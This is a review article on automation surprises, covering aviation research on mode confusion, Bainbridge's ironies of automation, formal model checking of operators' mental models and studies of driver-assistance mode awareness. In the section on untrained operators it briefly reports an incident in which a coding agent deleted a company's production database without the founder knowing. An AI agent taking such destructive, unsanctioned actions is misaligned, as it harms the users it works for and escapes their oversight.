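# Explaining automated systems to untrained operators and helping them recover from automation surprises

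## Automation surprises and the people who meet them without training

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did. For example, a heating controller might leave a house cold while somebody is at home, or an AI agent (software that uses a language model and other programs to carry out a task in many steps) might delete files its user meant to keep. Often the system has followed its rules and no part has failed, but the person expected those rules to do something different.

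Psychologists and engineers developed the concept of automation surprises in the 1980s and 1990s by studying airline pilots. The people who now encounter these surprises are often drivers, patients or office workers who were never trained on the system they are using. Much of what researchers learned from pilots also applies to these people, but aviation's main remedy, training, mostly does not.

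### From the flight deck

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft for its time. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and errors. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report to NASA, extends Wiener's list of the questions pilots ask when they describe incidents. The extended list includes "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

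After airliner accidents at Cali and Nagoya and an incident in Connecticut in November 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration convened a team that included Woods and Sarter to study how crews and flight-deck systems work together. *The FAA Human Factors Team Report* came out in June 1996.

Woods and Sarter take their definition from *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a handbook chapter that defines these surprises as situations in which something the automatic flight system does, or does not do, surprises the crew. The problem starts before the surprise, when a pilot gives a command that would have been right under a different setting, or the system changes its own setting in response to its sensors. From then on, the crew is wrong about what the system will do, but nothing looks wrong. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey in aviation, includes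 this delay in its definition. It describes the surprise as the end result of a deviation between expectation and behaviour, which the crew discovers only on noticing something strange.

In Woods and Sarter's studies, crews usually noticed a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the instruments. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time to recover. But surprises rarely had serious consequences for the Dutch pilots surveyed in *Automation surprise* (2017), who reported about three a year each.

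### Mode, mental model, feedback and transparency

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input or situation. On some microwave ovens, the number keys set the cooking time in one mode and the power in another, so pressing 5 can mean five minutes or half power. Mode confusion is believing that the oven is in one mode when it is in the other. The wrong key press that follows is a mode error. Woods and Sarter stress that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device on which one key press has several meanings.

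A mental model is a person's working idea of what information a system has, what it can do and what it will do next. Somebody who comes home to a cold house and turns the thermostat to 30 degrees, hoping to reach 20 sooner, is treating it like a tap that runs faster the further it is turned. A simple thermostat only switches the heating on and off, so the house warms no faster and then keeps warming past 20. This person seems to have borrowed a model from taps, which makes Norman's claim in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) a little too strong. He held that people build such models entirely from what the system shows them, their surroundings and their instructions. But a person who has read no instructions depends heavily on the device to correct a borrowed model.

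Feedback is the information a system gives a person about what it has done with a command or is doing now. The light in a lift button is feedback that the press has registered, and without it people press again. Transparency is broader and refers to how far a system shows its current state, its reasons and its expected next actions while it runs. A car's navigation screen shows all three when it displays the car's position, the traffic jam that caused a change of route, and the next turn.

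### Three conditions that recur

Woods and Sarter found that automated systems are most likely to surprise users when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the system's present and future behaviour is weak.

A tool that moves only when somebody moves it rarely surprises that person, because they have just chosen the action. An autopilot that changes mode on reaching a certain altitude can surprise people, as can a heating controller that drops to its "away" setting when a phone leaves the house, because the command was given hours earlier or built in by a designer. With AI agents, the system's action can become separated from the person's choice within a single exchange. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes how a coding agent reads a request, chooses an operation and runs it while the person sees one turn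 of a conversation.

Gaps in mental models turn out to be common even among professionals. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had surprised a crew, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. In the easiest event, an aircraft made a sharp turn towards the radio beam that leads to the runway and flew straight through it; 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest, an aircraft missed its altitude restrictions on a correctly programmed descent, and the figure was 21%. Performance had no significant relation to flying experience, to experience with automation or to where the pilots had learned about it. (Some pilots may have been explaining aircraft they did not fly, which would lower the scores.)

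A pilot flying by hand would overshoot the beam for the same reasons as the autopilot, but the descent depends on calculations that the flight computer does not display. People seem to explain a machine's behavior well when it hits limits they would hit themselves. An untrained operator may have little to reason from except this comparison with human performance, which fails where the automation is most complex.

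Weak feedback keeps the mismatch hidden. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot gave no hint that it was compensating more and more, and when it could compensate no further, the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggests that a first officer at the controls would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

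The information was technically available, because the autopilot turned the same control wheel that the pilots used. Norman's paper also describes a flight on which the autopilot quietly held the wheel over to balance a fuel leak. In an informal simulator replay of that flight, the second officer did not notice the wheel's position despite having read the incident report. One replay proves little, but it fits a distinction that Woods and Sarter draw from their own studies. Data are available if they are present somewhere, but how observable they are depends on how much mental work a person must do to extract their meaning. Woods and Sarter judged the mode indicators on 1990s flight decks to be very low in observability.

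Operators need to be able to predict what the automation will do next, as well as see what it is doing now. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends displays that support such prediction, because people who cannot predict can only react, and in fast-moving work they may not have time to recover.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, explains why the person in charge is so often badly placed to help. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever can be automated and leave them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

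Automating the rest of the work makes it harder for operators to take over and to monitor the process. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process swinging back and forth around its target. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace it. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has only minimal information. Monitoring is difficult because, as experiments on vigilance had shown, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

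Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average, yet they have had less practice. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge based the argument on other people's studies of process operators and pilots. The proposed remedies, which include simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift, assume that the operator has an employer. Norman accepted that the problems Bainbridge listed were real but blamed them on missing feedback, because the same thing happens without automation. For example, in a 1979 commuter-plane crash, the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, because that captain hardly ever answered even under normal conditions.

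The choice between these diagnoses matters in practice for people without training, because householders won't get simulator sessions for a boiler, but a designer can build better feedback into it. Norman admitted in 1989 that designers did not yet know how to do this well. Their attempts gave people either too little feedback or a constant, irritating stream of it.

### Operators without training

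An untrained operator is a person who must use, supervise or rescue an automated system without professional training in that system. Research papers often use the terms "non-expert", "novice" or "lay user". A fire crew, for example, has plenty of training but may have none in the driverless car that is blocking its road. Untrained operators also include drivers of partly automated cars, householders, patients who wear automatic insulin pumps, carers who look after somebody else's device, warehouse staff who work beside robots, and people who hand office work to AI agents. Some did not choose the system and were only nearby when it stopped.

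Pilots have training, procedures and colleagues that these people lack. A patient at home at night, for example, may have only a leaflet and a telephone number. Pilots train before they move to a new type of aircraft and return for further training afterwards, partly in simulators, where they can rehearse failures they may never meet in service. They have procedures to follow, and airline policies restrict the use of awkward functions. One of the training managers Woods and Sarter interviewed said that knowing "when to click it off" mattered most. A colleague can also help a pilot notice a problem. On the flight with the fuel leak, the second officer mentioned an odd gauge reading without understanding it, which prompted the captain to look for the cause.

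Lack of training matters more than it appears to, because skilled operators compensate for poor design and make its flaws harder to see. Woods and Sarter concluded that the flaws of cockpit automation did so little damage because crews worked around them. If so, similar flaws should do damage more often among people who know no workarounds, although this is inferred from the pilot studies, not measured. The difference between pilots and untrained operators is also one of degree, since some airlines taught pilots only a basic set of modes and left them to learn the rest on the job.

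Untrained operators do have one advantage in that many of their machines can simply stop. Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap. That works for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for an aircraft in flight or a car in the fast lane.

AI agents widen the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of fixed-function machines, whereas ordinary users give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. An agent's possible actions are therefore hard to foresee. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, describes them as harder to foresee than those of cockpit automation.

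Wang and colleagues analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and found that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model. A journalist could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept producing declarations of love in February 2023, but a company's founder learned only afterwards that Replit's coding agent had deleted the company's production database in July 2025. Collections like this contain only the failures that reached the public, so they show what can go wrong but give little indication of how often it does.

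### The operator's tasks, in order

The operator of any system has to notice that something is wrong, then make the situation safe, diagnose the cause, get the system working again, and change how it will behave in future.

Suppose a family wakes to find the house at 12 degrees. They notice because they are cold, not because they saw the controller's screen, much as the pilots noticed the aircraft's behavior before the instruments. They first put an electric heater in the baby's room to keep the baby safe. Then they look for the cause and find the controller in away mode, which it entered when one parent took their phone to a night shift. They can restore the heating with one press, but the house will be cold again after the next night shift unless they also change the rule that ties away mode to that phone.

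Making the system safe comes before diagnosing the fault because diagnosis takes time. Bainbridge treated the two as needing different skills, and warned that an operator who has to act quickly cannot draw on a wide knowledge of the plant's state. A system can do part of the work of making itself safe if it has a safe stop, a state it can enter by itself in which waiting for help adds little danger.

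When an operator diagnoses an automation surprise, the error may be in the operator's understanding of the system or in the system's model of the world. Here, the family did not know about the phone rule, and the controller used the correct setting for an empty house while someone was home. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes such automation as literal-minded, meaning that it cannot detect whether its model matches the actual world. A failure explanation, a message giving the reason a task stopped or went wrong, can help with either kind of error.

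In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed pilots' incident reports and found that recovery need not involve a return to manual control. This matters for people who could not do the job manually, such as a patient who cannot calculate an insulin dose. Someone other than the person who noticed the fault may also restore the system. For example, a warehouse worker can clear the aisle around a stopped robot and leave the repair to a technician.

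Operators need controls as well as information to change what an automated system will do next. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say designers must build in two properties from the beginning: observability, so that people can see what the system is doing and will do next, and directability, so that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need. Woods and Sarter had already warned against supplying one without the other. A user who can see the machine's reasoning but cannot redirect it may know exactly what is wrong with its solution and still have no way to change it except by taking over the whole job.

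## How an automation surprise arises

A house can be cold in the morning for several reasons, all of which feel the same to the family. The temperature sensor may have failed, leaving the controller to act on a false reading of 21 degrees. The controller may have gone into away mode without showing it anywhere the family would look. Or the screen may clearly show "away", but the family may think this is a holiday setting that somebody has to switch on. Mauro and colleagues list the same causes of automation surprises for pilots: undetected failures in sensors or other systems, displays that give too little information about the system's state, and wrong mental models.

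A remedy for one of these causes often does nothing for another. The house needs a second sensor, or some other automatic check, to catch a failed sensor. Explaining the heating rules to the family won't help, because the controller is following them. A hidden mode needs a better display. A family that misunderstands the word "away" needs an explanation, or a controller whose away mode does what people expect. Showing the word in bigger, brighter letters wouldn't help them. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, concludes that no single approach can prevent these surprises.

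Real automation surprises often have more than one of these causes. Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009 after its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, developed a fault. According to Dekker (2023), the system that controls engine power on this aircraft always takes its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot the crew has selected. The pilots' training and manuals left this out and suggested that the crew had enough protection against a fault on the left side. The surprise therefore required both the faulty altimeter and the pilots' wrong mental model, which came from official documents.

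Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 of the pilots' incident reports they analysed. Human error in operating the automation played a part in 66% of them, and the flight automation or another technical system was apparently the trigger in 24%. But in just over half of the cases involving error, the pilot was trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. "Human error" also doesn't explain why the slip led to a surprise. Trippe and Mauro point out that typical displays do not clearly show the path the pilot has programmed, so a programming slip can go unnoticed until the aircraft is well off course.

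### A cruise control with five levels

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses a surprise in a machine simple enough to describe completely. One rainy night Degani was driving in slow traffic and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. His exit ramp ran downhill, then up to a bend at a busy junction. He took his foot off the accelerator and the car slowed as he expected, but when its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control cut in. The car sped into the junction, which was luckily empty, and he lost control of it.

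The paper divides control of the car's speed into five levels, each combining a state of the machine with a state of the driver.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver | How the car gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed | Driver switches it off, from any level |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Controls the speed | Driver switches it on |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls the speed | Driver brakes at level 4 or 5 |
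| 4 | Engaged, but overridden | Holds the accelerator down | Driver presses the accelerator at level 5 |
| 5 | Engaged and controlling the speed | Does nothing | Driver presses "set speed" or "resume", **or the car slows to the set speed at level 4** |

Only the change in bold happens automatically. The driver makes all the others directly, with a hand or a foot.

Degani's own model on the ramp was much simpler. It had only one state, ordinary driving, in which the car speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator and slows down when the driver releases it. This model had worked for ten miles because a car at level 4 behaves that way as long as it stays above the set speed.

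Nothing in the car could have corrected him. The switches look the same at level 2 as at level 4, and this model of car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. Yet when the driver lifts off the accelerator, a car at level 2 goes on slowing down, while a car at level 4 takes over at 40. Andre and Degani call the combination of driver and machine non-deterministic, meaning that the same action in what looks like the same situation can have two different results. They stress that this holds even for a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system. (Level 3 seems to look the same too, since braking does not move the switch, although they do not discuss it.)

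The display was at fault here, and the driver it misled was a researcher who specialised in mode errors. A light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would have distinguished the two levels. It would not have helped a driver who believes that pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as pressing the brake does, because that driver could see the light and still expect the car to keep slowing. One way to tell a poor display from a mistaken belief about the rules is to ask whether a person who knew every rule, but remembered nothing of the last ten minutes, would still have been surprised. If so, the display is leaving out information the operator needs.

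Andre and Degani deliberately account for the loss of memory in their analysis by requiring that people be able to track a system's state from its display alone. This is a standard for designers, not a finding about drivers, and someone with a better memory would have taken the ramp without trouble. But it's sensible for a device that people use when they are tired. It is close to a necessity in a shared home, because the person who finds the system in away mode may not be the one whose phone triggered it, and so has nothing to remember.

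### Finding mismatches by computer

A small table can hold the car's five levels, but not a heating controller with schedules, phones and a remote app. Degani and Michael Heymann later developed a formal comparison that a computer can carry out. The analyst describes the machine and the user's model as two separate sets of states and transitions, then runs them together, so that each combined state is a pair. On the motorway, the pair was "ordinary driving" for Degani and "level 4" for the car. The computer searches for pairs in which the person has the wrong mode in mind, or in which one side can make a change that the other does not include. The motorway pair is harmless until the car slows to 40 and the machine moves to level 5 with no matching change in the driver's model.

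In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) does the same kind of comparison with an existing computer science tool, the model checker. This program tries every possible sequence of events in a system with a finite number of states and reports any that breaks a given rule. Engineers had mostly used model checkers on computer hardware and communication protocols. Rushby's innovation was to write the operator's mental model as a second machine running beside the real one, with the rule that the two must agree.

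The test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that height on the autopilot. This turned on "altitude capture", the setting that stops the climb at the chosen height. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode and turned altitude capture off, since the new mode was doing that job. A tenth of a second later, the captain happened to adjust the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with no height limit. The only warning was that a small window on the display had gone blank. Passing 5,000 feet, the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" and levelled the aircraft off at about 5,500. He was wrong about the cause, because altitude capture had been on and the autopilot had turned it off.

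Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether altitude capture is on. The pilot's model needed only one, the belief that a limit applies. It switches on when the pilot turns on altitude capture, and off when the aircraft reaches the height or the pilot cancels. The rule that must always hold is:

*pilot expects a limit = (altitude capture is on) or (autopilot is levelling off)*

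The program found a sequence of three events that breaks it.

| Event | Altitude capture | Autopilot mode | Pilot expects a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Climbing | No |
| Pilot turns on altitude capture | On | Climbing | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen height | Off | Levelling off | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Off | Climbing | **Yes, wrongly** |

The search took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The simulator study had already revealed this surprise, so the program's later findings are probably a better argument for the method. Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had examined the case by hand and proposed keeping altitude capture on until the aircraft reaches its target height. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new surprise: a pilot who told the aircraft to hold its present height would now cancel the capture without knowing it.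 After Rushby repaired that, the program found another. Pressing the capture button a second time during levelling-off appeared to cancel the capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. After one more change, the two models agreed in every state. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but their published analysis did not report these.

The method can also test a display. Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit could flip at any moment, and the program found many mismatches. Rushby then added a light showing whether altitude capture was on, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action. This result depends heavily on the pilot always looking, and real crews tended to notice surprises from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their instruments.

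A clean result therefore doesn't prove that there are no surprises, and the purpose of the approach is only to find them. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* describes such proofs as applying to a suitably scaled model of a system. Rushby says he has no idea whether the specification matches the real autopilot. The approach also leaves out most of human thinking, including the difficulty of recalling the right mental model and the demands on attention.

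For products that untrained people use, the mental model is harder to obtain than the system model. Rushby suggests taking a plausible mental model from training material or from specialists, but householders receive no training. Some of Rushby's other suggestions suit these products better. A designer could check the instruction manual against the machine, or check the mental model that fitted an older product against its replacement, since customers will expect the new product to work like the old one. Rushby also proposes measuring difficulty by the number of states in the simplest mental model that can track the system. If that number is large, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

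All of these methods need the machine's behaviour in the form of rules, and a system that learned from examples has such rules for only part of what it does. A car with automatic steering has explicit modes, which a model checker can compare with the driver's idea of when the steering is on. But whether the car follows a faded lane marking in low sun depends on a trained network, and there is no short list of states and transitions to compare with the driver's expectation. Similarly, an analyst could check the rules for when an AI agent must ask permission to delete files, but those rules don't show which files the agent will pick when asked to tidy a folder. A product could pass these checks with every mode visible and still surprise people through its learned behaviour, which retraining may change without changing the modes.

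### Two accounts of the person

The formal methods take the person's wrong belief as given. Psychologists have tried to explain where the belief comes from and why it lasts, but they disagree about how much the person's attention accounts for it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two effects that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, which happens when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. The paper explains both in terms of attention. In this account, as long as nothing contradicts a person's trust in the system, they check it less and less, a process that resembles what psychologists call learned carelessness. As a result, they lose track of the situation.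 Even a single failure may then reduce their trust considerably.

*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) starts from the idea that people understand events through a frame, a working explanation that links what they have observed and directs what they look for next. A farmer and a sailor watching the same clouds will look for different signs. People keep a frame as long as it is plausible, and often explain away the first things that don't fit. A surprise occurs when the frame stops being plausible and the person has to adjust it or find another. On this view, an expert is someone who can recognise the cues that a frame is wrong. The evidence came from interviews with 20 airline pilots, 14 of them instructors or examiners, who described 48 surprises. The paper draws no statistics from these descriptions because they varied so much in type and depth.

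The sensemaking account seems to explain Degani's drive better than the complacency account does. His frame was "I am driving this car myself", and ten miles of evidence supported it until the jolt. A complacency theorist might point out that he was bored and tired and had stopped keeping track of the cruise control, but checking the dashboard every minute would not have helped, because nothing on it showed that the system was engaged. Complacency is a better explanation when the information was displayed and the operator didn't look at it.

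The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If attention is the problem, people need help to keep checking, but if frames are the problem, they need clearer cues that something does not fit and practice with ambiguous situations. In an experiment that Rankin and colleagues cite, airline pilots dealt quickly with emergencies presented as they had been in training, but failed to recognise similar ones in a different context. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, got pilots to plan more for contingencies, but the links they found between specific behaviours and better performance were no longer significant after statistical correction.

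### What the Dutch pilots reported

*Models of Automation Surprise*, by Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker, compares the two accounts using the survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that produced the estimate of about three surprises per pilot a year. Of these pilots, 180 described their most recent surprise. In about 90% of these cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

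De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each account, and the pilots' answers favoured sensemaking on all three. They reasoned that if complacency were the explanation, a surprise should damage trust, but 59% of the pilots reported no change and only 9% reported a loss in the upper half of the scale. Complacent pilots should also need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but 89% had noticed the surprise themselves. Finally, they should blame too much trust or a lack of awareness, but few did. By far the most common answer, given by 63%, was a system malfunction.

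The figure of 89% is the weakest of these. Pilots can report only the surprises they know about, and the questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" That wording strongly favors surprises that pilots discovered themselves. None of the Dutch pilots said that air traffic control had discovered the problem. But in the American incident reports, Trippe and Mauro found that controllers had noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same moment in 20% of cases, and in 69% of those where the aircraft had strayed sideways off its course. Pilots may be more likely to file a report when a controller has noticed the problem, so 20% could be too high for ordinary flying, but the Dutch figure of zero looks too low. In any case, even an inattentive pilot might notice unaided once the aircraft does something odd enough.

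The finding on trust is somewhat better evidence, although it rests on one question about a past event. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that a single failure *may* reduce trust considerably, and an average can't easily refute a claim about what may happen. Their prediction also concerns people who have seen nothing go wrong for a long time. Pilots who experience three surprises a year, nearly all harmless, have little reason to change their minds after the latest one.

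The argument about causes depends on what pilots meant by "malfunction". De Boer and Dekker note that the word could mean that the system was broken, that it worked logically but not as its designer intended, or that it worked as intended but the pilot expected something else. They consider the last meaning most likely because regulators certify aircraft systems to high standards, so they count the 63% as lack of understanding. This is a large inference, because the pilots' answer, taken at face value, supports neither account.

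Some evidence supports their reading. Many of the pilots whom Mauro and colleagues tested could not explain the behaviour of automation that was working properly, and someone who can't explain it might well call it a malfunction. In the survey, 63% blamed a malfunction and 59% lost no trust, so at least 39 of the 180 pilots did both, which would be odd if they thought the equipment had really broken. But some surprises do begin with a fault, as on flight 1951, and we cannot separate these from the misunderstandings using the survey.

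The paper's percentages are based on different totals, which affects the comparison more directly. Pilots could tick several causes, and they gave 315 reasons for the 180 events. The 63% for malfunction must be a share of the events, because 63% of 315 would be more answers than there were pilots. The paper then reports that only 38 pilots, or 12%, mentioned too much trust or complacency, but 38 is 12% of the reasons and 21% of the events. Lack of awareness likewise rises from 8% of the reasons to 14% of the events.

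This matters because the paper puts lack of knowledge about aircraft systems at 19%, which appears to be well ahead of complacency. It does not state the base for that figure, or for the 24% who blamed a wrong manual input. If both were shares of the 315 reasons, the five causes it names would leave almost no answers for the other five options on the form, so both are almost certainly shares of events. As a share of events, complacency (21%) is slightly ahead of lack of knowledge (19%), and the ranking no longer supports the sensemaking explanation unless one also accepts the reinterpretation of "malfunction".

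Pilots also rated how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, and their answers still slightly favour sensemaking. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave lack of knowledge 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and lack of awareness 2.6. But people are not well placed to report their own complacency, since they may not know they weren't paying attention. *Automation surprise*, the original analysis of the survey, looked instead at how often pilots had surprises. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience and in more complex control modes, which suggests a problem of understanding. They were also more frequent on duty periods of over eight hours, which could as easily be a matter of attention.

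The survey leaves room for both accounts, which are compatible because a tired person may look less often and also misread what they see. The accounts differ more in how well they apply to people without training. The complacency account relies on an ideal of how much people should have watched the system. That makes sense for a pilot, or for a driver whose steering assistance needs supervision. But a family asleep upstairs has no duty to monitor the boiler, so a designer cannot count on anyone checking it. The designer has to make sure that whatever the family notices first in the morning points them towards the cause.

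## Showing drivers which mode is active and what they must do

A driver, unlike a sleeping householder, may have to watch the automation at one moment and be free to look away at the next, depending on which mode is active. Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Under conditional automation, the driver may stop supervising in certain conditions, such as free-flowing traffic on a highway, but must take over when the car issues a take-over request. (Engineers call these Level 2 and Level 3, on a scale from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere.)

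Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it can do and what the driver must still do. A driver who can name the active mode may still not know whether it allows them to let go of the wheel. The car's behaviour gives few clues, because the car steers itself and keeps its distance from the one ahead in both hands-on and hands-off modes.

### Similar controls and silent changes

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) describe a modified Volvo that offered both partial and conditional automation. In September 2022, 16 people drove it on a city highway in Gothenburg. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated the conditional automation. Drivers started partial automation with one button and could end it with the same button, by braking or by holding down the accelerator. Conditional automation instead needed a long press on two buttons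 to start or end it, and the researchers told people not to use the brake or the steering wheel in that mode. When the car could not detect the lane markings, partial automation stopped steering but kept controlling the speed.

Drivers do not always notice such changes. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, describes an Australian road study in which drivers thought the car was still in automated mode after it had returned to manual control, largely because the display was unclear. In other cases, drivers had switched the system off themselves by turning the wheel slightly or knocking the cruise-control stalk. Drivers also struggled to tell "available but not active" from "active but not currently intervening", an ambiguity similar to the one in Degani's cruise control.

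### What drivers expect after they intervene

Drivers often intervene briefly without meaning to switch everything off, and what the car does next depends on its maker. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the United States and Britain, about who would mainly be controlling speed, distance and steering after various interventions. They then compared the answers for partial automation with nine brands' owner's manuals from 2021 to 2023.

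| Driver's action | Expect the driver to control speed | Expect the driver to steer | What the nine brands do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87% | 77% | All stop controlling speed; five stop steering |
| Turns the wheel | 46% | 94% | None stops controlling speed; five stop steering |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 44% | About half go on controlling speed |

The clearest mismatch is over what happens to the car's speed after the driver turns the wheel. All the brands follow the same rule, but nearly half the respondents expected something else. A driver who steers onto an exit ramp expecting the car to slow down by itself could find it holding its speed. The 23% who expected the car to keep steering after the driver brakes would be wrong in five of the brands, and for a moment nobody might be steering. On average, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people seem to have been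 fairly sure of rules that vary from one car to another.

Some of the disagreement over steering may come from the wording of the question. Many lane-keeping systems only assist, so respondents could reasonably say that the driver is "mainly" steering even while the system is on. This does not explain the answers about speed, which adaptive cruise control (cruise control that also keeps a distance from the car ahead) handles completely. Only 435 of the respondents had used adaptive cruise control, but people who borrow or rent a car often haven't used it either. The survey also recorded what respondents expected, not what they would do on the road.

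For conditional automation, respondents left more of the work to the car. After braking, 48% expected the car to keep steering, and 34% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel. A take-over request removed most of this doubt, as fewer than 10% thought the car would keep doing any of the three tasks.

Respondents agreed much less about how to take over. They could choose several actions, and 73% would put their hands on the wheel, 55% would brake, 46% would turn the wheel and only 34% would press a button. In the Gothenburg car, the correct response was to press a button. Two drivers there instead put their hands on the wheel after a take-over request, as most survey respondents would have, and assumed that this was enough. A request that names the required action would help, as would a car that accepts the actions people are likely to try. Kim and colleagues propose that all automated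 functions switch off after a take-over request and that carmakers use consistent rules.

### Functions that owners do not know they have

These questions assume that drivers know which functions their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, tested this with 1,487 Americans who owned or leased cars from model year 2021 or later. According to an equipment catalogue, all the cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Yet 17.1% of the drivers said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. They were wrong more often about lane keeping but slightly more confident about it, with 77.5% very or fully confident of their answer, against 73.4% for adaptive cruise control.

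Drivers who think their car has no lane keeping may mistake a tug on the wheel for a fault. The opposite error is probably more dangerous, because a driver who wrongly believes the car will steer may wait for it to do so. This study could not detect that error because every car had both functions, so anyone who said "yes" was right, including those who guessed.

Drivers who were both confident and correct most often gave having used the function as their reason. Those who were doubtful and wrong disproportionately said they had never tried it or had no information about it. Accuracy also rose with newer cars, from about 61% for lane keeping in 2021 models to over 90% in 2025 models.

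Inexperience mattered in the earlier survey too. *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) re-analysed its 838 responses and found that about 6% of people did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control. People who drove less than 5,000 kilometres a year and those without a car of their own were over-represented in this group. They are also the least likely to have a dealer explain the system to them or to own a car long enough to learn it.

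### Clearer displays

The Gothenburg drives used two displays, both with images and sounds. Display A showed only the most relevant information for each mode. An earlier study had found that it could leave drivers unsure of the system's state and their own responsibility, so the researchers designed display B to be more explicit about both. Each driver used one display on the way out and the other on the way back, in random order. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) counted 64 errors.

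| Type of error | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an action that was wrong or unnecessary | 19 | 18 |
| Confusing the modes | 10 | 15 |
| Failing to take a required action | 2 | 0 |

Only five drivers took wrong actions, such as trying to start conditional automation where it was not available. Eight drivers confused the modes. All the drivers had received an explanation of both modes before setting off.

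The researchers then used what drivers said during the trip and in interviews afterwards to identify the most likely source of each error. They attributed 28 errors to a misunderstanding of what the system was for, 13 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations that often came from the media, and 11 to trusting the system too much in a particular situation. They conclude that drivers' preconceptions have a stronger influence than the interface, and that better interfaces cannot be the only solution.

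The evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Errors persisted with a more explicit display, but the researchers could attribute each error only to one of four driver beliefs, so they could never have traced one to an unclear display. One driver let go of the wheel under partial automation and complained that "it's not clear when it wants to help me", which could easily be a criticism of the display. The study was also not designed to measure which display worked better, and with so few drivers, the rise from 10 to 15 cases of mode confusion is weak evidence that display B made things worse. Some of the errors were not dangerous, such as when drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road during conditional automation and so missed the benefit of the feature.

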